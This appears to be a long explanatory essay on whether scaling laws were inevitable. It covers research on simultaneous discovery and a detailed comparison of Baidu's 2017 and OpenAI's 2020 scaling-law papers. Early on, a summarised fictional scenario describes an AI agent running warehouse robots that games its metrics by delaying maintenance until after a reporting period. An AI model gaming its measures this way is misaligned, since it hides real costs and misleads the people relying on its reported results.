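David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, explored a similar idea in an alternative history, *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* (2025). In his story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Altman or DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories still adopt the transformer, because it helps with translation and runs well on many chips at once, but nobody talks about making it ever larger.

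In this scenario, cloud companies start selling weak language models in 2021 as another infrastructure product, and the models hardly grow for the next few years. Hobbyists are the first to train much bigger ones, using stolen data. They see a significant improvement but can't afford to continue. Big firms then adopt the idea without announcing it. Models don't reach the compute of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, until 2025, about three years later than they actually did.

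From there growth is very fast, because chips have kept improving in the meantime. By 2026 a model as big as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more, and by early 2027 companies are spending billions on much larger ones. By 2028 this world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress starting from the real 2025.

Safety goes badly in the story. Engineers who have never heard the twenty years of argument about machines with their own goals treat each failure as something to patch. An agent in charge of warehouse robots learns to delay maintenance until just after a reporting period ends, which produces an impressive quarter followed by a bad month. Vendors respond by selling "variance control", and a few laboratories start studying the problem because downtime costs money. By the time people see safety as urgent,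 they have already handed much of their infrastructure and decision-making to AI.

Manheim writes that "none of this is evidence" and calls it "merely a story". He offers it to caution people who assume that, without the safety-minded laboratories, the world would have had more time to make AI safe.

The scenario would be implausible as a forecast. Its training sets are on track to grow from trillions of tokens to quintillions within months, far more text than people have ever written. The fast finish also depends on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, licensing its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, a change unrelated to who worried about AI. Without that licensing, a late rush for chips might have run into shortages, and the delay might have lasted.

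The story also removes three companies and two decades of debate, which is a far bigger change than taking the five researchers in dispute here out of OpenAI. And Manheim agrees with those who blame the safety community that it accelerated progress. He disagrees with them about whether a delay would have done any good.

### Obvious only in hindsight

Conjecture answered the claim that others would have done the work by arguing that few people were in a position to do it. Markets pick up good ideas quickly only when many informed people compete to find them, and before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier of AI, under little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest for years. In the comments, Conjecture's writers said they thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had set the field's direction by drawing attention to scale. Without them, they thought,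 the field might have turned to hand-written symbolic rules, or to small networks that each handle part of a problem.

Their main example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. Christiano replied that people inside the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and that it caught on at about the time models became good enough to use it. If he is right, the technique needed larger models to be useful, which makes it hard to use the example to play down the role of the people who scaled them.

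Conjecture also argued that a small early gain compounds into a large one later. A commenter answered with the simplest model of compounding, dC/dt = kC, in which capability C grows in proportion to itself. Multiplying C by m then brings every later level of capability forward by (ln m)/k, so a discovery that doubles capability saves one doubling time, whether it comes early or late. On this model, how much a discovery speeds up later progress depends only on how long everyone else would have taken to make the same gain.

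The delay could be smaller still if progress follows a trend that depends only on time, because an early breakthrough would then make little difference to what comes much later. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology, described attempts to tell from past data whether progress has worked this way, but called the work very preliminary.

Manheim also replied to the commenter under his essay who had called Yudkowsky a catalyst. He complained that people seem to assume technology is predetermined, and asked whether Microsoft or Facebook would have focused on large language models, given their goals and incentives. He added that societies had neglected solar and nuclear power for decades when excitement and market pressure were missing. Barnett and colleagues answer the nuclear example by arguing that countries can easily do without nuclear power while coal and gas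 do the same job. That argument applies less clearly to language models in 2019, when few people could say what job a giant one would do.

The reception of GPT-3 supports Conjecture and Manheim. Many experts scoffed at it even after they could read the paper, so it is hard to believe that the field as a whole was about to build a similar model. But one rich company with a few determined believers would have been enough to build one.

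### The questions of fact

Both camps accept most of the dates in the record. They disagree about the answers to four questions.

1. Was it the same discovery? Baidu in 2017 and OpenAI in 2020 both published power laws. If the two findings were essentially the same, researchers outside the group got there first. If the earlier one lacked whatever made people willing to pay for GPT-3, its date matters much less.

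2. Was it independent? A company that built a giant model because it had seen GPT-2 or GPT-3 cannot show what would have happened without them. Christiano's critic applied this test to RLHF. The critic refused to count Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, and asked for teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced.

3. Who else would have paid? Someone with enough chips and money also had to be willing to spend them on a single language model. Google clearly had the chips and the money.

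4. How soon? "Someone else would have done it" is equally true of a delay of six months and a delay of ten years, and participants in the forum discussions have suggested both. The moral weight of the excuse is a separate matter, but nobody can judge it without some idea of the delay.

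## What research on simultaneous discovery shows

The idea that someone else would have made the same discovery is much older than AI. Sociologists have collected cases of independent discovery for more than a century, and several concluded that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist. If that is true in general, it is probably true of scaling, and Amodei's group deserves little credit or blame for it. But the early evidence consisted mostly of famous successes, and newer studies with better data have found more mixed results.

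### From a list to a theory

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It includes the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Nine people appear as claimants to the telescope. Ogburn and Thomas thought that each invention grew out of earlier ones, and Kelly (2010) quotes their question in *Convergence*: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's short summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they added the condition that the preconditions had to be in place.

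Ogburn found it hard to say what the preconditions for an invention were. The wheel puzzled him because he thought people had very probably invented it only once. Rolling logs and domesticated animals were evidently not enough, and he could only guess what else was needed.

The gaps between discoveries on the list also vary widely. Bell and Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Gregor Mendel presented his work on heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered it in 1900. Both cases count as multiples, but the gaps imply that without the first discoverer, the discovery would have come hours later in one case and 35 years later in the other.

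Robert Merton turned the observation into a theory in a 1961 paper. Drawing on 264 multiples, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those that only one person is known to have made. He thought many of these were multiples that the first publication had cut short. Someone who is halfway to a result reads it in a journal and drops the project without leaving a trace, so historians record only one discoverer. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts scientists' anxiety about priority among Merton's more plausible arguments, since they would hardly worry so much about being first if they thought nobody else was close.

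Merton also cited Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries were still unknown when he died. Other scientists made the same discoveries independently. This is better evidence than most, because nobody could have copied Cavendish's results or stopped working on a problem because he had already solved it.

Still, the theory is difficult to refute, because multiples confirm it and any singleton may be a multiple that was cut short. To test it on a particular singleton, a historian would have to find the people who were close to the same discovery and stopped, and they seldom publish anything about it.

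Merton was more cautious about the inevitability of discoveries than many people who cite him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed. He warned that if the number of people working on a problem falls far enough, its solution "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was arguing against officials who wanted to save money by giving only one grant per problem. The warning applies well to giant language models in 2019, when very few organisations could afford to build one and fewer still wanted to.

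He also thought that repeated discoveries could be useful. Scientists often publish results that nobody notices, as Mendel did, and a result is more likely to be noticed if several people announce it.

Merton still thought that brilliant individuals made a difference. In his account, other people would eventually have made all of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many of them. He described a genius as "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". For example, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, appears in five entries on Ogburn and Thomas's list, which he shares with twelve other people. Without Thomson, those twelve, working on separate problems, would probably have produced all five results anyway.

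One could make a similar case for Amodei's group. Others believed in scale, measured learning curves or controlled large budgets, but few could do all three at once. On Merton's view, such a group matters mainly because it makes discoveries happen sooner.

### Multiples by chance

The psychologist Dean Simonton recalled in The Psychologist that, as a first-year graduate student at Harvard, he told a professor he wanted to study creative genius. The professor called this a bad mistake, arguing that creativity came from a social and cultural system and that the frequency of simultaneous discoveries, or multiples, proved it. Simonton later tested a rival explanation, that chance alone would produce about as many multiples as historians have found.

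The test uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many independent attempts each have a small chance of success. Suppose there is a large stock of possible discoveries, and that each of them gets λ independent successes on average over some period. The probability that exactly k people make a given discovery is then

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 1, the probability that nobody makes it is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. The probability of exactly one discoverer is also 37 per cent. For two it is 18 per cent, and for three or more 8 per cent. Out of 1,000 possible discoveries, that gives 264 multiples, which happens to be the size of Merton's collection, so the two are easy to compare:

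| Independent discoverers | Poisson model, λ = 1 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The model fits quite well for multiples with two to four discoverers. It assumes that people try things and that sometimes two of them succeed at the same thing. It does not include a spirit of the age or a moment when a discovery becomes ripe. Multiples can therefore be common even though no particular discovery is certain, and in this example the discoveries that nobody makes outnumber the multiples.

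In the model, the 1,000 possible discoveries average one success each, so there are 1,000 successes in total, and 368 of them belong to people who were alone. If we removed a random successful discoverer from history, there would therefore be roughly a 37 per cent chance that nobody else made the discovery in the same period. For a discovery to be 95 per cent certain, it would need an average of three independent successes, because the chance of no success would then be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent.

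*Busses Come in Threes, Why Do Proofs Come in Twos?* (2011), a blog post about mathematics, treats proofs of a theorem as arrivals that begin when researchers first think of the conjecture. If proofs arrive at a steady rate r, the average number after t years is λ = rt, and the chance that nobody has found one is e^(−rt), which shrinks towards zero as time passes. Under this model, everything discoverable is eventually discovered, so the disagreement about inevitability becomes one about how soon a discovery would come, which depends on r. The post assumes that researchers work in isolation, and notes that this was much more realistic before e-mail.

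In 1983, the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected to the assumption that successes are independent of each other, arguing that news of one success discourages other people. They preferred a version of the model in which each discovery makes another less likely, which is close to Merton's idea of multiples cut short.

Historians can't tell from the lists which version is right. Simonton simulated six versions with different assumptions about whether researchers hear of each other's successes and failures. All six produced the same pattern of discoveries made by two, three or four researchers. They gave different numbers for the discoveries nobody makes, which historians can't count.

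### The long tail

The model fails in the bottom row, where it predicts four cases with five or more discoverers, but Merton had seventeen. It would also predict only about two such cases for Ogburn and Thomas's list, which has thirteen.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for this pattern on a much larger scale. They searched more than 40 million journal articles using the disruption index, a score that is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the older works it built on. They took a high score to mean that a paper had replaced its most-cited reference. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated papers that had replaced the same reference as versions of one discovery. For example, they group Watson and Crick's paper on DNA with one by Franklin and Gosling because both replaced an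 incorrect model by Pauling and Corey.

A few discoveries had far more versions than a Poisson model predicts, so the number of papers per discovery had a long tail. The same was true of Merton's 264 cases, of 1,434 that Simonton had collected, and of 880 from a database of protein structures. Li and colleagues accept that this contradicts Merton's mathematics, but they conclude that it supports his main claim, arguing that discoveries come from their historical context and are therefore inevitable.

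The conclusion doesn't follow, because we would expect a long tail if some problems attract much more attention than others, and uneven attention makes the neglected discoveries less certain. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have 1.9 discoverers on average and the other half have 0.1, for an overall average of one. Compared with a case where every possible discovery averages one, discoveries with five or more discoverers are about six times as common, but the share that nobody makes rises from 37 to 53 per cent.

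Researchers who influence each other could also produce a long tail, and Li and colleagues describe multiples as "not independent". In their DNA example, Watson and Crick had seen data from Franklin's laboratory before they built their model, so we can't tell from the two papers what either pair would have done without the other.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the disruption index is unreliable for this purpose. On 11 November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle. Their papers appeared in the same journal issue and cited each other, so the index treats each as earlier work that the other built on. The mutual citations lowered their scores from 0.085 and 0.80 to −0.11 and −0.64. A study that keeps only papers above 0.2 would probably miss one of the best-documented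 multiples in physics. This criticism does not undermine the long tail, which also appears in three collections that do not use the index.

Kim and colleagues developed another method, training a model on a network of citations so that papers used in similar ways by later researchers ended up close together. Among 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society, they looked for pairs that were each other's closest neighbours and had appeared in the same year. They found 18,417 pairs, too many to check by hand, so they read only the 80 papers with more than 300 citations.

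They classified 64 of the 80 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. Only 34, or about 43 per cent of the 80, were independent in the sense that the authors acknowledged a rival's work, so the result supports Merton less strongly than the total of 64 suggests. The method also selected these papers because they had a close twin. It is a good way to find multiples, but it was not meant to estimate what share of discoveries are multiples.

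Both studies therefore show that important discoveries often overlap. Neither includes discoveries that nobody made or measures how much later a discovery would have come without one of its discoverers. Li and colleagues come close to conceding the point about time when they write that funding, infrastructure and collaboration do not determine whether breakthroughs happen, but do shape how and when. People who blame Amodei's group for shortening the time to dangerous AI are mostly arguing about timing.

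### How often researchers are anticipated

To find out how common multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) are, researchers need to start from all discoveries, not only the famous ones. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several attempts to do this in *How common is independent discovery?* and notes that the old lists of multiples show only that several people can have the same idea. *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, an essay in Nautilus, adds that chance discoveries can easily look inevitable in hindsight, since nobody can rerun history to check.

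In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever published their results before they could. This had happened to 63 per cent at some point in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had happened to their current project. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

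Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, provide better data, because almost all of them deposit their results in a shared database before they publish. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these confidential records and found that two teams had unknowingly worked on the same protein at the same time for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues counted new technical terms that caught on, and found that 5.6 per cent of them first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks that figure is too high, since some of those papers had the same authors.

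The rate seems to be far lower for patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to whoever invented something first, and held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. These proceedings led to 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period, a rate of 0.02 per cent.

Clancy uses the academic figures to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing a typical paper's idea in any given year, the probability that nobody does so for twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰).

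More people pursue important ideas. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a protein structure would attract, using only information available before anyone had started work on it, and found that many more teams competed over the more promising proteins. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

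Clancy therefore also tries a rate of 10 per cent a year, which lowers the chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years to 12 per cent. He calls this a lot of redundancy, and it is over the history of science, but it is less impressive over the history of AI. At this rate, the chance of rediscovery takes between six and seven years to reach one half, which is longer than the time from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

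He distinguishes between ideas that people can see will matter and those that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect". The first kind attracts many competitors, but the second can go undiscovered for a very long time, because if the only person working on such an idea gives up, there may be nobody to take over.

Engineers could see in advance that it would be useful to predict how much a larger data set would help, and groups at Bell Laboratories, Baidu and elsewhere worked on it. By Clancy's reasoning, several groups were therefore likely to discover how to make such predictions. By the same reasoning, the decision to train a giant language model at a cost of millions of dollars could easily have depended on a few people, since the experts who scoffed at GPT-3 were probably not trying to build one themselves.

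His figures are only a rough guide to scaling. They describe papers, proteins and patents, and they depend on the assumption that the chance of rediscovery is the same every year. But the chance that someone would try a very large model presumably rose as chips got cheaper.

### Separate discoverers, shared tools

Some of the strongest cases of independent discovery involve people who could not communicate. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* cites the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used to add up powers of whole numbers. They appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. The historians who examined the case found it especially striking because the numbers are very specific and do not follow from any general trend in the mathematics of the time.

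However, isolation more often leads people to work on different things. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when scientists lost most of their access to enemy journals and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with every year of the war, whereas each side should have kept finding the same things if discoveries were simply waiting for the right moment.

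Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Scientists who seem to reach the same idea independently may do so partly because they read the same journals.

Simultaneous discoveries can help in assigning credit even when they have shared causes. Suppose two laboratories find the same thing because both read the same papers and bought the same chips. If one had never existed, the other would still have had the papers and the chips. The overlap is therefore good evidence about what would have happened without one of them, provided that neither was following the other.

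Two physics papers from 2013 are an example of simultaneous discovery. Miyake's team and Aidelsburger's team each used optical lattices, grids of laser light that hold very cold atoms in place, to recreate a standard model of electrons in a magnetic field. The papers appeared in the same volume of a journal, and Kim and colleagues quote a note in which Miyake's team wrote that it had recently learned of similar work by the other group. Both teams had the same theory and similar equipment, which helps explain how they arrived at the experiment separately.

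### Kuhn and the conservation of energy

All these counts depend on someone judging that two people made the same discovery. The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn questioned such judgments in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), which examines one of the most famous multiples.

The law of conservation of energy says that energy can change form, for example from motion to heat, but the total stays the same. Kuhn identified twelve Europeans who grasped an essential part of it in the decades before 1850. Four of them, Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz, stated a general principle and supported it with numbers. Four others, including the engineer Sadi Carnot, worked out that heat and mechanical work could be exchanged at a fixed rate, but did not extend this to the rest of nature. The remaining four, including Michael Faraday, thought electricity, heat and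 motion were all forms of a single force, but had no general way of measuring it.

Kuhn found that hardly any two of the twelve had said the same thing. They seem to have discovered one law because later readers know the finished theory and recognise parts of it in each man's work. At the time, some of them did not see what their ideas had in common, even after reading each other's work.

Ogburn and Thomas ran into the same difficulty. They list the conservation of energy with five names and the mechanical equivalent of heat with four, and Mayer and Joule appear in both entries. Combining the entries would give one discovery with seven discoverers, while dividing them further might give several singletons. Some of the long tail may therefore come from historians putting broad labels on loosely related work.

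Kuhn traced the overlap to conditions that many of the twelve shared, such as new experiments that turned one kind of force into another, a practical interest in steam engines, and a German school of philosophy that looked for unity in nature. These conditions made it likely that several people would find parts of the theory at about the same time, though they did not make it equally likely that any one person would put the parts together.

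The number of people who discovered scaling also depends on how the discovery is defined. If it is defined as "error falls predictably as training data grows," there were several discoverers, the first of them by 1993. The list is much shorter if the definition also requires a reason to spend millions of dollars on a single language model. The economist Don Patinkin later proposed a stricter test, under which the supposed discovery must be the central message of each author's work.

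## Whether Baidu in 2017 and OpenAI in 2020 found the same thing

Greg Diamos was a founding engineer of Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory. According to a speaker biography, MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, he discovered scaling laws at Baidu, "authoring the first paper two years before OpenAI". He was the fourth of nine authors on the Baidu paper, which came out in December 2017. OpenAI's paper followed in January 2020.

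Others have since taken up Baidu's case. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* covered the debate that followed a November 2024 podcast in which Dario Amodei recalled seeing speech models improve with scale at Baidu. Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* (roughly, "Baidu's most ruthless ex-employee") appeared in 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. It traces scaling laws to the same speech project and credits Amodei with naming them later, at OpenAI.

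The dates settle who was first only if both laboratories found the same thing. Kuhn argued that the twelve people credited with discovering energy conservation had not all found the same thing, which is a good reason not to assume it here. The two papers also differ in their experimental variables, measurements and recommendations.

### How Baidu measured its learning curves

Hestness and colleagues wanted to predict how much accuracy a larger data set would buy. They took leading designs for four tasks (translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition) and followed roughly the same procedure for each:

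1. They shuffled the training data and took slices of it, each about twice as large as the one before, so that the largest was hundreds of times the size of the smallest.
2. They removed weight decay and similar techniques, which keep a model from memorising its training data but also limit how much it can learn.
3. On the smallest slice, they trained many versions of the model with different numbers of layers and units. They kept the version with the lowest error on a separate set of examples.
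4. They used that result to guess which sizes would suit the next slice, trained models of those sizes, and continued up to the largest slice.
5. They plotted the best error for each slice on logarithmic axes and measured the slope of the line, which is the exponent of the power law.

All this took about 50 years of time on graphics chips, and the longest single runs lasted six weeks. The points formed straight lines in all four fields, but the slopes differed greatly:

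| Task | What the error measures | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, word by word | Loss | −0.066 | 14% |
| Language, character by character | Loss | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% |
| Images | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 51% |

Theorists had expected an exponent of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that ten times as much data cut the loss by 68 or 90 per cent. Baidu's results mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35, and its researchers could not explain why. Language models improved most slowly. The exponent for word models was −0.0656 before rounding, so halving their loss would take about 39,000 times as much text.

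The slope also hardly depended on the design of the model. Word models with four layers were about 1.5 per cent less accurate than models with two, but as the data grew, both improved at the same proportional rate. A very different kind of network gave nearly the same line. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design lowers the line without making it steeper.

The paper also covered model size. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. The researchers therefore measured how fast the model had to grow with the data. For their main word models, they found that the best size grew as data to the power 0.69, so with ten times the text, the best model was about 4.9 times larger.

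The way the team tuned its models probably made the lines look a little straighter than they were. When large language models did worse than the trend predicted, the team took this as a sign of poor settings and tuned them further, which usually brought them back to the line or just above it. Using the trend to decide which runs need more work tends to produce points close to the line. It was still sensible engineering, and the result has held up well since.

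### How OpenAI extended the measurement

Kaplan and colleagues studied only language, but in much more detail. They trained transformers on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into numbers. They also varied the amount of text, the length of training, the number of examples per step and the shape of the network. Shape made little difference, much as Baidu had found for architecture.

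The law for parameters, with its exponent of 0.076, was one of three. The other two relate loss to data and to compute:

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

D is the number of tokens. C is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each), and the formula assumes that the researchers divide the compute well between model size and training. Ten times the data cuts the loss by 20 per cent, and ten times the compute cuts it by 11 per cent. OpenAI's formulas have positive exponents because the variable is in the denominator, so 0.095 corresponds to −0.095 in Baidu's notation.

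According to the paper, some of these trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of more than ten million. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude for compute, six for parameters and only a little more than two for data. Baidu had trained its word models on between 0.1 and 40 per cent of a billion-word collection, a factor of 400, so OpenAI tested the data trend over a similar range, though its largest training set contained about 40 times as many words as Baidu's.

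Baidu's word models gave a cut of 14 per cent and OpenAI's models 20, but this difference in the data exponents is not evidence that the laboratories found different laws. Baidu's character models gave 19 per cent on text from the same collection as its word models, so the exponent evidently depends on details such as the text and how the researchers divide it up. Goldstein, in *scaling laws*, describes work by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) that predicts the data exponent from statistics of the text, including how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess as the model is given more of the preceding text. If they are right, two laboratories with different texts should expect different exponents.

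OpenAI's larger advance was to put model size and data into one formula:

L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

Here N is the number of parameters. The constants differ slightly from those in the separate laws because the team fitted them together. The formula gives these losses for four combinations, two of them with a model larger than any the team had trained:

| | 2.2 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens |
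|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.62 | 2.37 |
| 10 billion parameters | 2.55 | 2.12 |

Making the model ten times larger barely helps with the smaller amount of text, because the shortage of data holds it back, but helps more than three times as much with the larger amount. Baidu had seen model size become the limit when its small speech models stopped improving, but it did not publish a formula for how the two limits combine.

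### The compute rule that Baidu nearly had

OpenAI then studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and text, a problem the Baidu paper does not solve. Kaplan and colleagues found that the usual practice of training until a model stops improving wasted compute. They calculated that a team should stop while the loss is still about 10 per cent above its final value. Compared with stopping at 2 per cent above, this reaches the same loss with 65 per cent less compute, using a model 2.7 times larger.

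"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (OpenAI, 2020) finds that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. Under this rule, a team with a hundred times the compute should train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. The discussion section includes the sentence "Big models may be more important than big data."

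Baidu's results imply a rough rule for dividing compute between model size and data, although its researchers never worked it out. If every model in the Baidu study passes over its text the same number of times, compute grows as model size times data, which is data to the power 1.69. Data then grows as compute to the power 0.59, and model size as compute to the power 0.41. With ten times the compute, Baidu's rule would give 2.6 times the parameters and 3.9 times the text, and cut the loss by between 8 and 9 per cent. OpenAI's rule gives 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text.

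Baidu's figures are closer than OpenAI's to the equal split that DeepMind found in 2022. This is partly luck, because Baidu was choosing the best model for each amount of text without considering how much compute training took. Still, the Baidu team was close, and Hestness and colleagues even proposed using their curves to project how much compute a target accuracy would require. They wanted this mainly to plan hardware, and did not ask whether a smaller model trained on more text, or a larger one on less, would have reached the same accuracy with less compute.

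### Why 0.69 and 0.74 do not contradict each other

OpenAI's paper reports one disagreement with Baidu. Baidu found that data had to grow faster than model size, while OpenAI found that it could grow more slowly, as model size to the power 0.74. Baidu's similar-looking exponent of 0.69 gives model size in terms of data, which means that data grows as model size to the power 1.45.

Baidu's and OpenAI's experiments tested different things. Baidu held the training text fixed and looked for the model size that worked best with it. A model that is too large for its text can overfit, which means it learns accidental patterns in the training examples that don't occur elsewhere. Baidu had removed the usual protections against overfitting, so beyond a certain size, larger models did worse.

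OpenAI held the model fixed and asked how much text it needed to avoid a noticeable penalty from overfitting. The team kept one of the protections and stopped training as soon as the error on new text no longer fell. Under those conditions it expected a larger model always to do better, so there was no best size for a given text. The compute rule answers yet another question, and gives another number:

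| Work | Question | Extra text for a model 8 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017 | Which model does best on this text? | 20 times |
| OpenAI, 2020 | How much text avoids overfitting? | 5 times |
| OpenAI, 2020 | What is the best use of this much compute? | 2.2 times |
| DeepMind, 2022 | What is the best use of this much compute? | 8 times |

Only the last two rows conflict.

Recent work supports the idea that Baidu's exponent depended on its method. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, also held the text fixed, but they increased weight decay as the models grew, and the best size kept rising with compute. Their extrapolation to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as DeepMind's rule would give, spread over a group of models that work together. That number deserves little trust,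 because it is far beyond anything they trained. But the work shows fairly clearly that the best size can keep growing on a fixed text if overfitting is suitably controlled.

### What was wrong with OpenAI's rule

The conflict in the table's last two rows mattered in practice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. At DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. So the 2020 rule overstated the case for giant models, which was the paper's most influential point.

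Researchers took several years to find out why. DeepMind's own explanation, in 2022, was OpenAI's use of the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each step. OpenAI had planned nearly all its runs for the same length, about 130 billion tokens, with a learning rate that fell gradually to zero at the end. DeepMind objected that a model halfway through such a run performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so measurements taken partway through understate how useful shorter training is.

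This explanation was plausible but apparently not the main one. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), Porian and colleagues repeated the study in 2024, changing one factor at a time, and recovered DeepMind's result even with a constant learning rate. They blamed three other choices: OpenAI left the model's output layer out of its count of operations, gave small models too long a warm-up, and did not adjust the training settings for each model size. Pearce and Song added that OpenAI had not counted the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers.

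These effects could be large. In the OpenAI paper, the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By DeepMind's ratio, that is the ideal amount of training text for a model with 79 million parameters, so a model of that size trained for the ideal length would have spent the whole run in warm-up.

The embeddings matter even more for small models. Kaplan and colleagues trained a two-layer model that has 390,000 parameters by their count, but its embedding table holds another 6.4 million. In their version of GPT-2, the table adds only about 5 per cent. From the first model to the second, size grows 3,750 times by OpenAI's count and about 230 times if the table is included. Leaving out the table therefore helped make the best model size seem to grow too fast. OpenAI left it out because the lines for different network shapes then fell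 on top of each other, which made a different scaling law look cleaner.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the 2020 paper, also points out a problem with its own rule. If data grew as slowly as the paper recommended, its law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than its law for data allowed, so the two laws could not both hold. The paper estimated that they would start to contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and said this was still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

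In the summer of 2026, Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language models at OpenAI, brought the matter to a wider public in a blog post. He said the original law was wrong because of a bug. The Chinese outlet 新智元 covered the story in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, whose title announces a scandal at OpenAI and a vast waste of compute. The article accused the company of misleading the whole field and blamed the falling learning rate for much of the problem. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* was a reply to this kind of story. Its account of the cause is better because it rests on experiments that tested and rejected the learning-rate explanation. It also points out that Almeida admits he missed the problem himself and asks only for a corrective note.

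DeepMind's paper also needed a correction. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found that a numerical mistake had stopped the fitting too early in one of the paper's three methods for estimating the rule. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged the mistake, and the corrected estimate agreed better with the other two.

Whether a company should follow even a correct rule depends on what it wants. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, more than ninety times DeepMind's ratio of tokens to parameters. That is a poor way to get the lowest loss from a given training budget. But a small model is cheaper to run, and a company that expects millions of users can save more on running it than it spends on the extra training.

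Both laboratories found that loss falls smoothly as models and data grow, and none of these corrections changes that. Researchers now argue about the constants, the exponents and the best way to spend money.

### The precursors and who cited them

Neither laboratory was the first to see error fall as a power of the amount of data. The Bell Laboratories team had used such power laws in a 1993 paper, which neither Baidu's reference list nor OpenAI's review of earlier work mentions. Someone at either company may still have known the paper, but the omission makes the result look like one of Merton's repeated discoveries, which people make again because the first announcement has been forgotten.

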